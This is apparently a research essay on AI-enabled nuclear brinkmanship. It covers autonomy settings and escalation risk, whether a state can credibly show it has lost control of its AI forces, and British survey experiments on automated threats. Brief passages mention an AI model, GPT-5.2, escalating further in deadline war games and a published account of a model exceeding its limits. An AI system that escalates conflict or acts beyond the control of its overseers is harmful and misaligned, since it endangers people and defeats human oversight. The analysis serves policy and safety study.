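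The earlier model lets a state choose its risk directly, and military strength plays almost no part. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off that leaders seem to have faced in some real crises. A state that uses more military power improves its chances in the fighting but also makes nuclear war more likely. Powell finds that a challenger will use less power when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* calls this the power-risk trade-off and treats limited conventional attacks as a way to manage it. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) also models conventional wars that might turn nuclear through accident or inadvertent escalation.

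Autonomy fits the 2015 model better, because machines that don't wait for people may both fight better and be more dangerous. Suppose winning a battle is worth 10, losing it 0 and nuclear war −990. If people approve every attack, the government has a 50% chance of winning and a 0.1% risk of nuclear war, so its expected payoff is about 4. Full autonomy raises its chance of winning to 80%, but this improves the expected payoff only if the risk of nuclear war stays below about 0.4%. A government might therefore refuse to turn autonomy up even though doing so would help it win, or turn it up just to win the battle, without meaning to frighten anyone.

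### Setting an hourly risk

Each autonomy setting would create a risk of war that builds up over time. Assume, with invented figures, that AI forces have a 0.01% chance of starting a nuclear war in any hour under a human veto, and a 0.05% chance without one. With the veto, the total risk reaches 0.24% in a day and 1%, the critical risk in the standard example, in about 100 hours. Without it, the total reaches 1% in about 20 hours and 1.2% in a day.

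A leader who trusted these figures could plan a crisis around them. If he accepted a total risk of 1%, he could keep the veto for two days while diplomats talked, which would use up almost half of that risk. He could then remove the veto and give the rival about ten more hours.

But a leader would not know the rates this precisely. Suppose the true rate for the setting he has chosen is equally likely to be 0.005% or 0.5% an hour. The risk over a day is then 0.12% or 11%. The lower figure is too small to make the rival give way that day, and the higher one is more than five times what he could accept if his limit is 2%. The average, 5.7%, is also above that limit, so he should not use the setting for a day unless he can learn more about it.

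He can't safely wait to find out which rate he has. After a day without a war, he should still put the chance that he has the dangerous rate at 47%. After a week, that chance would fall to about 30%, but by then a force with the dangerous rate would have had a 57% chance of starting a nuclear war.

A hundredfold range is plausible because the leader faces two unknowns. The setting affects how often the machines attack without orders, but the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war also depends on how both governments respond. If one unauthorised attack in ten led to nuclear war, an hourly risk of 0.05% would mean an attack about every 200 hours. If only one in 100 did, the same risk would require an attack every 20 hours, and few commanders would tolerate forces that attacked without orders more than once a day. Tests could measure how often the attacks happen, but the government would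 mostly have to guess how often they would lead to war.

### A switch that the rival may not see

When a government puts nuclear forces on alert, it may move bombers, recall crews and send ships to sea, all of which a rival can watch for. A drone looks the same whether or not a person can veto its attacks. If the government removes that veto by changing only the software, it may face more danger without putting more pressure on its rival.

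The threat can also fail if the rival is unsure whether the veto has been removed. In the example above, removing the veto raises the risk over a day from 0.24% to 1.2%. A rival that thinks there is an even chance that the government has removed it will estimate the risk at about 0.7%, below the 1% needed to make it give way. A government that had removed the veto would then be running a risk high enough to move a fully informed rival, without getting this one to give way.

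President Nixon had a similar problem with a nuclear alert in October 1969. Sagan and Suri recount in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that he ordered it to show leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. He kept it secret from the American public and relied on Soviet intelligence to notice. American troops went on fighting in Vietnam for more than three years, so the alert did not bring the quick settlement he wanted.

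A government could instead announce the change. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, because humans would no longer decide whether to fire if the rival crossed a set line. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous ships programmed to attack anything that comes too close, and sorts the possible results by whether the ships are predictable and whether the defender has convinced the attacker that they are.

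If the ships are predictable and the attacker believes they are, Sacks calls the result "Tripwire Deterrence", which he considers the most stable of the four cases. If the ships are unpredictable but the attacker believes otherwise, the defender is bluffing. If the ships are predictable but the attacker doubts it, only the attacker is uncertain. Sacks calls it "Brinkmanship Deterrence" when the ships are unpredictable and the defender has not convinced the attacker otherwise.

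That last case is only partly what Schelling had in mind. Schelling's threatener wants the rival to know that nobody can be sure what will happen. Sacks has no separate category for a defender who conveys this uncertainty. His defender always tries to claim that the machines are reliable. He therefore wants governments to test and demonstrate autonomous weapons openly, which would make crises safer by replacing a risk with a clear line.

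For brinkmanship, the easiest settings to use may be the ones that a rival can observe without access to the software. A government could send 50 autonomous ships into a disputed strait, then 100, and bring them home again if the rival backed down. The rival could count the ships, although it would still have to estimate how dangerous each one was. [How a government might prove the setting itself is a separate difficulty.]

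### Two reasons to turn autonomy up

Even if the rival sees the change, it may not see it as a threat, because armed forces have ordinary military reasons to increase autonomy. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, and CSIS points out that when jamming, terrain or distance cuts this link, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course. Autonomy also saves labour, since a typical strike in Ukraine with one small drone takes three to six people. Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous drone with its V2U.

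A rival that sees a government remove human vetoes during a crisis could therefore conclude that the government is trying to frighten it, protecting its drones from jamming, or about to attack. The rival might give way to a threat, but it would have no reason to make concessions over a precaution against jamming, and it might attack first if it expected an attack.

The two purposes also call for different behaviour after a concession. If the government removed the vetoes to put pressure on the rival, it should restore them once the rival withdraws its troops, but if it removed them because of jamming, it will want to leave them out for as long as it expects jamming, even if the rival withdraws. A rival that suspects jamming was the reason will doubt that a concession would make it safer.

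The government could make its purpose clearer by stating in advance which demand the change was tied to and when it would reverse the change. It could also make a change that had no military use, such as removing the veto from ships in a quiet area where speed doesn't matter. Such a change would be hard to mistake for a battlefield precaution, but commanders would have the strongest reason to object to it, because it would only add to their danger.

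### When a crisis differs from the tests

An autonomy setting is only useful if it has roughly the same effect in a crisis as in testing. Sacks argues that real combat often falls outside the conditions in which developers have tested a weapon, so users can trust it only in conditions that the tests and data cover. Similarly, in Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, although its authority had not changed.

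Leys thinks some of this uncertainty will remain. An enemy with more adaptable weapons could exploit a perfectly predictable weapon, so designers have a reason to leave some unpredictability in. Experience may not reduce it much either, because what armed forces learn from a clash between two systems may not apply to the systems that replace them.

The Department of Defense recognises part of the problem. Its directive calls for testers to look for unexpected behaviour, and its chief of operational testing can require separate tests of each new operating state. Changes to how a weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. Testing could become a huge task if a government wanted many degrees of risk, since five controls with three levels each would give 243 combinations.

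Testers may have less time in future. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warns that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asks how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing.

The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels," which sets only a maximum. A government practicing brinkmanship needs a rate that is neither too high nor too low, and finding one is a much harder engineering problem.

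Testing could remove the danger that the government wants to measure. If engineers learn enough about unauthorised attacks to predict their frequency, they will often know the cause and be able to fix it. Sacks likewise expects autonomous weapons to become more reliable as developers collect more and better data. To keep the risk at a chosen level, a government might have to tell its engineers to leave a known fault in place. It could avoid this by programming a random element into its weapons, but the result would be close to Schelling's roulette wheel and would not need AI.

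### Turning autonomy down again

Autonomy may be harder to turn down than to turn up. Leys describes a fictional war in which the United States orders a few autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese warship they meet in the South China Sea. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but the news can't reach one of the submarines, and it sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they can't call the submarines off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

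However, brinkmanship doesn't require every machine to respond. If the rival in the standard example faces a 2% risk, the government has to remove only about half of that risk. If it could recall 95 of 100 similar submarines, the risk from the remaining five might be tolerable. But the submarines it can't reach may be the most dangerous, because they have gone longest without new orders.

A fail-safe rule like the one for American bombers would make Leys's submarines safer to use for brinkmanship but less useful in battle. If their authority to attack had expired after, say, six hours, they would have stopped long before the ceasefire. But they would also have stopped in the middle of the war, soon after the satellites went down, when the navy most needed them to act alone.

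Commanders may resist lowering autonomy even when their links work. If both sides have removed human approval and one restores it, that side's drones must wait for a person while the other side's do not. In the earlier battle example, restoring human approval would cut the chance of winning from 80% to 50%. A commander who thought the fighting might resume would find that hard to accept. The disadvantage would be smaller if the rival's forces had already left, but the rival may not want to leave while the drones are still at their most dangerous setting. Both sides might have to lower autonomy together in small stages, and each would need a way to check that the other had done so.

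### Exercises that could settle it

Researchers could start by running one force through many simulated crises at three or four autonomy settings. They would check whether unauthorised attacks became more frequent as autonomy increased, and by how much. In the earlier example, a system with a human veto made a wrong attack every 200 hours and a system without one did so every 100 hours. Over 10,000 simulated hours each, these systems would make about 50 and 100 wrong attacks, a difference researchers could easily detect. Much rarer attacks would take far longer to measure, since ruling out a rate above 0.01% an hour with reasonable confidence would take about 30,000 hours without an attack.

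They should then try to predict the rate in situations they had not used for calibration, including jamming, deadlines and an opponent using unfamiliar software. If the predictions were usually within a factor of two, a leader could plan around the settings with some confidence. If they were often wrong by a factor of ten or more, he would be like the leader who can't tell a 0.12% risk from an 11% one.

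Live exercises could test whether autonomy can be turned back down. CSIS wants the American military to begin experimenting with autonomy in exercises, and to assess the risks as it gradually expands what machines may do. In some of those exercises, commanders could order a force to resume requiring human approval during a mock battle while an opposing team jammed its communications. Observers would record how many units obeyed, how long they took, and how much worse the force fought afterwards.

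The opposing team could also try to work out the setting from the kind of intelligence a real rival would have. With three settings, random guesses would be right about a third of the time. If the team did no better than that, changing the setting would put no pressure on a real rival unless the government found another way to reveal it. Observers should also ask the team why it thought the setting had changed, because a team that noticed the change but mistook it for the start of an attack might strike first.

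## Whether a rival would believe that a state's AI forces are beyond its control

A government that could set the level of danger precisely would still have to convince its rival that it could not call off its AI forces. It would want the rival to believe this whether or not it was true, because a government with a secret off switch gains as much as one without if the rival gives way, and runs less risk of war. The rival knows this, so it has almost no reason to believe the claim on its own.

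In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that there are essentially two reasons why rational states fail to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Either they have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly commit to keeping the bargain. Both problems arise with AI forces. A government will struggle to prove that it has lost control, and if it succeeds, it will struggle to promise credibly that the danger will end.

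### Why paying for the claim may not help

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two costly signals that leaders can use to make a threat more convincing. Sinking costs means spending something now that the leader won't get back, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands means ensuring that the leader will be worse off later if he backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Tying hands serves them better on average, but it also makes war more likely.

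These signals reveal resolve because a determined leader will accept a greater loss to send them than one who is pretending. They cannot show in the same way that a government has lost control of its AI forces. Suppose a government has the usual payoffs of 10 for winning, 0 for conceding and −990 for nuclear war, and a convinced rival gives way nine times in ten. If the rival stands firm, a government that really has lost control faces, say, a 1.5% risk of war, and concedes if no war follows. Its average payoff is about 7.5. A bluffer with a working off switch can concede without that risk, and averages 9. The bluffer would therefore accept a greater loss than the honest government to make the claim convincing, so a rival could not tell the two apart by how much they were willing to lose.

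A useful signal would have to make a bluffing government give up more than an honest one. The obvious candidate is destroying the off switch, which an honest government has already given up. If a government could do this in front of its rival, the rival would have good reason to believe that the government no longer controls its AI forces.

### Nothing to throw out of the window

A state that automates its forces may have nothing it can visibly destroy to prove that it has given up control. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation "resides in software", so a state will find it hard to demonstrate before a crisis. They compare a state that automates but can't prove it to a driver in Chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer swerve, but the other driver doesn't know that. Such a state would have less flexibility and face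 a more dangerous crisis, without gaining any leverage.

Horowitz had developed this concern in his article *When Speed Kills* (2019). *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI of a talk on the same work, identifies two features of autonomous weapons: they can operate faster, and people may have less control over what they do. A rival can easily observe only the speed. If a gun fires a tenth of a second after a target appears, nobody approved that shot, but somebody might still have been able to stop the gun a minute later.

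Proving control is also much easier than proving its absence. A government can show that it is able to stop its drones by stopping them once in front of witnesses, but to show that it can't, it would have to rule out every secret command, spare radio link and back door. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz's view that even arms control limits on these weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques."

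Letting the rival's inspectors read the code would show them how to defeat the weapons, and the government could load different code after they left. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists opacity among the problems that modern AI brings to weapons, so even if the code stayed the same, inspectors might read all of it and still not know how a system would respond to an order to stop. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that systems that keep adapting after deployment will be even harder to vouch for.

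The Soviet Perimeter system shows how little outsiders may learn about the automation of a state's forces. Horowitz and colleagues report that former Soviet officials disagree about how automated it was, and that some say the military never put it into service. A rival in a crisis might have only days to judge such a system, whereas historians have had decades and many interviews. Perimeter is the best-known case of nuclear automation, but it was not a signal to the enemy. Moscow kept it secret from Washington, and according to former officers, its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was assured.

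Special hardware might eventually help a state show that it has given up control of its AI forces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices designed to verify how AI chips are used in data centres could perhaps be adapted to military systems such as drones. If a device could prove that a drone would reject both new code and a recall order, a rival would have reason to believe that the drone was beyond its owner's control. But other states would still need to check that the owner had installed the device correctly, without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise treats proving the properties of one country's AI to another as an unsolved technical problem.

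The hardware proposal works best if both sides want verification. In arms control they often do, but the target of a threat may prefer not to verify it, because proof would give it more reason to back down. If the target declines to inspect the drones, it can keep doubting that they are beyond the government's control, and the government will have created a danger without gaining anything from it.

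A government might be more convincing if it put its AI forces out of radio contact. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a rival could accept, without having to trust any code, that a deeply submerged drone can't receive an immediate recall order. But the rival still wouldn't know whether the drone came up every few hours to listen for orders.

### Demonstrations and statements

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim to have activated an automated nuclear system more believable through a demonstration or test, public statements, or private statements to the target. A government could use the same methods to support a claim that nobody can recall its AI forces, but a bluffing government could imitate each of them.

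To demonstrate that it cannot recall its drones, the government might invite foreign observers to an exercise in which they keep fighting after a commander tells them to stop. A bluffer could stage the same exercise by sending a false code and keeping the real one secret. Sacks expects that if China saw a new American autonomous weapon, it would infer that the United States was hiding better ones. A rival that watched the drones ignore one recall order could similarly assume that another would work. The exercise would still rule out some bluffs, because a state whose drones cannot fight without operators could not stage it.

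Public statements are supposed to tie a leader's hands, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that this works to some extent even in autocracies. But a leader who bluffs suffers for it only if someone catches him, and a threat that leaves something to chance makes that unlikely. When Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets would fly automatically, the West could in principle have exposed him by sending in the tanks. A leader who claims only a 2% risk of war is much harder to expose. Suppose the rival thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, stands firm, and nothing happens. It should still put the chance that the claim was true at about 49.5%. Admitting that he can't control his own forces would embarrass a leader straight away, but equally so whether he was honest or bluffing, so the embarrassment wouldn't help the rival tell which he was.

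A defence minister could tell his counterpart the same thing in private without having to answer to voters. A private warning carries some risk, since the rival may respond by arming, finding allies or attacking. But a bluffer may also accept that risk if the prize is large enough.

Schwartz and Horowitz also consider deliberate ambiguity, like American policy on whether to defend Taiwan. A government that only hints at having lost control damages its reputation less and provokes its rival less. Hinting especially suits a government that is bluffing, because it never has to say anything false, but the rival then has even less reason to believe that control has been lost.

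Whether a rival believes the claim may depend more on the circumstances than on the message. Schwartz and Horowitz expect belief to depend on the stakes, the country's technology, its leader's appetite for risk and what the target's spies find out. A claim made over a minor dispute would be hard to believe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links an insecure second strike to risky AI, so a rival might take the claim more seriously from North Korea than from the United States. However, history should make a rival sceptical of any state that makes the claim. Reiter finds that leaders prefer sinking costs to tying their hands, because sinking costs leaves them free to avoid a war.

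### Who benefits from being half believed

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a claim the rival only partly believes can add to the risk it sees. This helps bluffers more than honest governments. In the standard example, the rival gives way only if it sees a risk above 1%. An honest government must keep the real danger below 2%, so the rival has to think the government's claim is more likely true than not. A bluffer can claim a danger of 10%, because he won't have to face it, and then needs only slightly more than a one in ten chance of being believed.

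If a government with ordinary stakes claimed to be running a 10% risk, a shrewd target would conclude that it was probably bluffing, because such a government could not tolerate that much risk. The claim is more plausible from the government facing defeat in the earlier example, which could tolerate a risk of up to 11%.

### What cheap machines reveal about resolve

If a rival thinks that a government is willing to escalate on purpose, it matters less whether the machines would obey an order to stop. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, examine whether a state can show such willingness by deploying autonomous weapons. Let p be the state's chance of winning a war, v the value of what is at stake, and c the cost of fighting. The state is resolved to fight if

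pv − c > 0.

The rival usually can't observe v or c, and a state with little resolve has good reason to exaggerate it. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that autonomous weapons make a threat more believable in an unequal conflict but have little effect between equals.

Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance (p) of beating a weak one and values the prize (v) at 10. If sending soldiers has a cost (c) of 12, its expected gain from fighting, pv − c, is −3, and it would not fight. If machines reduce the cost to 2, the expected gain rises to 7. The weak state can see that carrying out the threat would cost its opponent little, so even a low-cost deployment of drones may convince it that the strong state would fight. Sterbenz and Trager note that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.

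Now suppose two nuclear powers each have an even chance of winning the same prize, and each could do damage worth 990 to the other. Replacing soldiers with machines again saves 10, but this only raises pv − c from −997 to −987. A state that sends machines shows that it is willing to lose them, but gives its rival almost no evidence of whether it would accept a nuclear war. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect equally matched states to keep using expensive signals, such as the small garrisons abroad known as tripwire forces. As machines do more of the fighting, a willingness to risk soldiers' lives may become a stronger signal.

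Cheap machines have drawbacks as signals even for strong states. Sterbenz and Trager think that costly mobilisations will come to look excessive for small disputes, and that strong states will stake their reputations instead. That can cause wars, because both sides then have a reason not to be seen backing down. Strong states may also be tempted to make threats over issues they would once have left alone, because machines lower the cost.

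Cheap machines are most convincing as a threat where a state has least need to claim it has lost control of them, which is a problem for brinkmanship. A strong state facing a weak one can threaten to attack deliberately. Between nuclear equals, a deliberate threat isn't credible, and the claim of lost control matters because the forces might escalate even though pv − c is far below zero. A government could station soldiers alongside its machines to prove its resolve, but the rival might then doubt that it had lost control, since a government would be unlikely to put its own people so close to weapons it couldn't stop.

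### Evidence that a government does not produce

Some of the most persuasive evidence may come from people who have no interest in helping a government make threats. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published details of what Claude Mythos 5 had done in July 2026, even though the details embarrassed them both. A foreign government that reads such accounts may decide that AI systems tend to exceed their limits, even if no one has warned it about a particular force.

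Incidents like this are better evidence that a machine might misbehave than that its owner couldn't stop it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recounts a case that bears on whether an owner could. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence system in automatic mode shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but didn't, because they trusted it. Horowitz and colleagues add that army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

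A rival that discovers an off switch can't be sure that anyone would use it in time, because crews might trust the machines for too long. A government could admit to having the switch and point to this risk. That would be more believable than claiming to have given up control on purpose, which governments seldom do, and the rival could check it against published accident reports.

Public evidence can also undermine a threat. If Congress passed the Senate committee's requirement that people be able to shut down autonomous weapons, an American president who claimed to have no off switch would have to explain why the military had broken the law. A more secretive government would have fewer rules to explain away, but outsiders would also have published less about how its systems fail.

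### The costs of being believed

A government that convinced its rival that it could not control its AI forces would probably convince its allies too. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. An ally that heard its protector could not stop its own ships might rely on that language, or ask the protector to remove the ships from the ally's ports. AI forces might make an ally worry less that its protector would not fight, but more that the protector's machines would start a war nearby.

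The government would also attract blame for accidents. If one of its drones sank a ferry, other countries would remember that the government had boasted that it couldn't control them, even if a hacker was responsible. The government would also find it hard to excuse a real malfunction, since a rival often cannot tell a malfunction from a hostile act.

A rival that believed a state's AI forces were beyond its control could also have less reason to negotiate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might not work against a powerful AI outside human control, because such a system may not weigh consequences or respond to signals as a government does. A rival that took this view might try to disable the machines instead of bargaining with the state's leaders.

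### A promise that is hard to keep

Schelling's kind of threat requires a government to promise that the danger will end if the rival complies. A government that has proved it can't stop its forces can't credibly promise that. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, it gains little by conceding, because it expects much the same danger afterward. If it believes the promise, it has reason to think that the government is still in control, and it may hold out in the hope that the government will use that control to avoid a war.

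A state that only pretends its AI forces are beyond its control faces a problem once its rival gives way. If it recalls the forces, it keeps its promise to withdraw them but reveals that it could have done so all along. The rival and every other government watching will then be less likely to believe the state in the next crisis. To protect the bluff, it would have to leave the forces in place for a while, which would make the rival wonder whether its concession had achieved anything.

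The conflict is less severe for deterrence, because a minefield can deter a rival without any promise from the state that laid it. Short-range AI forces could deter in a similar way if the rival trusted their fuel limits more than their software.

For compellence, one solution is to have the machines detect a concession and stop automatically, like Schelling's black box. The rival would have to believe that the software would ignore its owner's orders but stop when the rival conceded. It would have good reason to doubt this, because *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. Or a neutral country could hold the only recall code and send it once the rival complied. The rival would then need to trust the neutral country, and the owner would have to convince both that it had not kept a copy of the code.

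Orders that expire look more promising. Suppose a government sends out submerged drones with authority to fight for a fixed period, and cannot reach them until it ends. At the invented risk of 0.05% an hour used earlier, a rival that conceded 12 hours into a two-day order would still face a risk of about 1.8%. With six-hour orders, the risk after conceding would be at most 0.3%. The government would have to choose to renew the order each time, but each renewal would add only 0.3%, and a government with a limit of 2% could credibly take that risk several times. The rival would need to believe only that nobody could reach the drones for six hours, which is much easier to show than that nobody could ever stop them.

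## Experiments on automated threats with British voters and legislators

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz told members of the British public and of Parliament that an automated threat was real and asked what they would do. The study therefore leaves open whether people would believe such a threat, but it is the most direct evidence on whether reducing human control makes a threat more effective.

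### The scenario and the samples

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

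In one version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if the country's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was already switched on.

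Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross Putin's line. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining the attack in defiance of the threat.

The first survey, in September 2023, sampled 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, sampled about 1,060 and used softer wording. It left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override it. In October 2024, 117 of the 650 Members of Parliament (MPs) took the survey with the softer wording through the polling company YouGov. Each member of the public read only one of the two scenarios being compared, but each MP read both, in random order, to get more information from the small sample.

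### What automation changed

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat under Putin's control.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
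| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the non-automated one. Support for defiance changed less, staying between 42% and 47% in both versions, so automation seems partly to have strengthened existing opposition.

Automation made no significant difference to how threatening people found Russia or to their support for military spending, contrary to Schwartz and Horowitz's predictions. This may be because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed them so much. If so, a government that has decided to make a nuclear threat provokes little extra foreign hostility by automating it.

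The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier draft of the article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report that MPs on average put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the non-automated one, and the chance of an accident at 28.2% and 26.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet support for defying the threat fell by about nine percentage points when a computer was in charge, a net change of ten or eleven MPs.

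The draft and the published article agree on the main results but differ slightly on one probability. If automation had no effect, the chance of a nine-point change would be about 1% according to the draft and about 2% according to the article. The draft tested only whether differences were greater than zero. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the figure, which may explain the discrepancy. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz say that members of the public were over 13 points more likely to believe the automated threat, compared with 12.3 in the article. Their summary mentions over 1,000 citizens, so it may describe the second sample.

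### How solid the result for MPs is

The fall of nine percentage points comes from sorting MPs into those who would support defying the threat and those who would not. The MPs answered on a seven-point scale, on which automation changed the average by only 0.18 points.

The choice of measure also affects how much of the threat's effect seems to come from automation. Before reading either version, respondents read one in which Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. Support for defying him was 13.3 points lower among MPs after the automated threat than after this vague warning. Automation accounts for about nine of those points, or two thirds. On the seven-point scale, it accounts for about a third of the total change of 0.56 points. The rest came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which Putin could do without giving up any control.

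Chance is another possible explanation. Automation made a statistically significant difference to MPs' answers on only one of three questions. If it had no effect and the answers were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level.

MPs may also have reacted to the contrast between the two versions, whereas in a real crisis they would face only one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that people seldom change their answers to please researchers, even when they know what a study is testing. That makes it less likely that MPs gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but it doesn't show that they would have reacted as strongly to the automated threat by itself.

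Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems a fair description of the results for the public. The finding that automation makes legislators more likely to back down needs another study to confirm it.

### Why MPs might yield to a threat they found no more likely

If the result is real, some MPs became more cautious for a reason other than a higher estimate of the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The first is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they can with a person. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving would be so severe.

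Schelling's formula does not predict this effect. An MP who is certain that the chance of nuclear use is 39% and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69% face the same average risk, so they should make the same choice if their payoffs are the same. The explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, apart from how bad those odds are. Many people do, but the survey did not measure how confident MPs were.

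The second explanation is that MPs would find it easier to justify backing down if they could blame an unprecedented machine. This fits Schelling's formula better because, like the excuse Johnson describes, it would make MPs tolerate less risk without changing their estimate of the danger.

Some separate evidence suggests that British legislators care about what voters will accept. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. When told that the public supported a nuclear strike on a non-nuclear enemy, respondents were more willing to endorse one. However, MPs might weigh public opinion differently when deciding whether to abandon an ally.

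Neither explanation accounts for why voters and MPs estimated the danger so differently. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better, though they admit the average MP is far from an expert. MPs may also expect a government to test such a system thoroughly before switching it on, which would explain why they didn't think it more prone to accidents. In an American survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend heavily on whether people think these weapons make more errors than weapons under human control. Trust in testing could therefore greatly affect how frightening an automated threat is.

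### The accident question measures the wrong danger

Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could help the threatener, but they asked about an accident that happens even if NATO does not cross Putin's line. The risk of such an accident is close to residual risk, which gives the target less reason to comply.

In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived risk of defying Putin by 12.3 points and the perceived risk of complying by over 13. The risk that people thought they could avoid by complying therefore hardly changed, and may have fallen slightly. MPs similarly estimated, on average, that complying would reduce the risk by 12.2 points under the threat Putin controlled and by 10.9 points under the automated one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

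Automation evidently made some people more willing to back down, although by this reasoning it should not have. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off after the crisis, so that complying would expose them to the danger only briefly. That would help a government practicing brinkmanship, because targets would expect the danger to end even without a promise. Or they may have wanted to avoid anything that sounded so dangerous, without comparing the two risks. In that case, the threat would work only until the target thought harder about it.

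The estimates also show how much the MPs must have valued defending Estonia. The payoffs used earlier were 10 for winning and −990 for nuclear war. An MP who accepted the average estimates for the automated threat should defy it only if conceding were worth about −142 or less, about a seventh as bad as nuclear war. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as such scales usually do, the average MP still leaned towards defying both threats. A treaty obligation to an ally may be worth that much to them, or they may think that one nuclear weapon would not lead to a full nuclear war. People who write down 39% in a survey may also not act as though they believe it.

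### How far the results apply to AI forces

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, so respondents did not have to decide whether Putin was bluffing. A real target would rarely have that assurance. Suppose people who doubted the claim treated the automated threat like any other. If they thought the claim had a one in five chance of being true, the 12.3-point increase in perceived risk would shrink to about 2.5 points.

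Schwartz and Horowitz think a partly believed claim could still work, but their surveys can't show this because they never varied how sure respondents could be. Abbink (2019) gives some reason to think uncertainty could help a threatener. In that laboratory game, two players could spend money on weapons, and the one with more weapons could pay to destroy nearly all of the other's ability to earn. Deterrence was stronger when players couldn't see how many weapons the other had. However, those players were uncertain about their opponent's strength, not about whether the opponent could still control his weapons.

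The surveys also tested an automatic threat like Khrushchev's, so only the accident question measured fear of something left to chance. A government that sent out AI forces and said it did not know what they would do would be making a vaguer threat, and Schwartz and Horowitz found that vague threats deter less. In the first sample, 54% supported defying Putin after his vague warning, but only 45% after an explicit nuclear threat. The vague warning did not mention a risk of losing control, so the comparison is only suggestive.

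Russia's computer also had no aim of its own. It followed a rule, so respondents had no reason to wonder whether it would choose its own moment to strike or continue after NATO gave way. An AI acting on its own initiative might do either, and the surveys don't show whether that possibility would make people more or less willing to concede.

The result for conventional weapons could differ from the result for nuclear weapons in either direction. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that automating armed drones is much less dangerous than automating a nuclear launch, so people may find AI-directed ships and aircraft less frightening. But Sterbenz and Trager point out that a government loses little by using machines, so respondents might expect it to use them deliberately. Loss of control would then add little to the threat.

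### A closer test of AI brinkmanship

A new survey could keep the invasion of Estonia but replace the nuclear launch system with AI-directed ships and drones in the Baltic Sea. In one version, Russian officers would approve every attack. In another, the machines would attack only if NATO aircraft entered a marked zone. In a third, the machines would decide when and what to attack, and Russia would say that it could not recall them for two days. All three versions should describe the same number of weapons at the same cost, so that cost could not explain any difference in responses.

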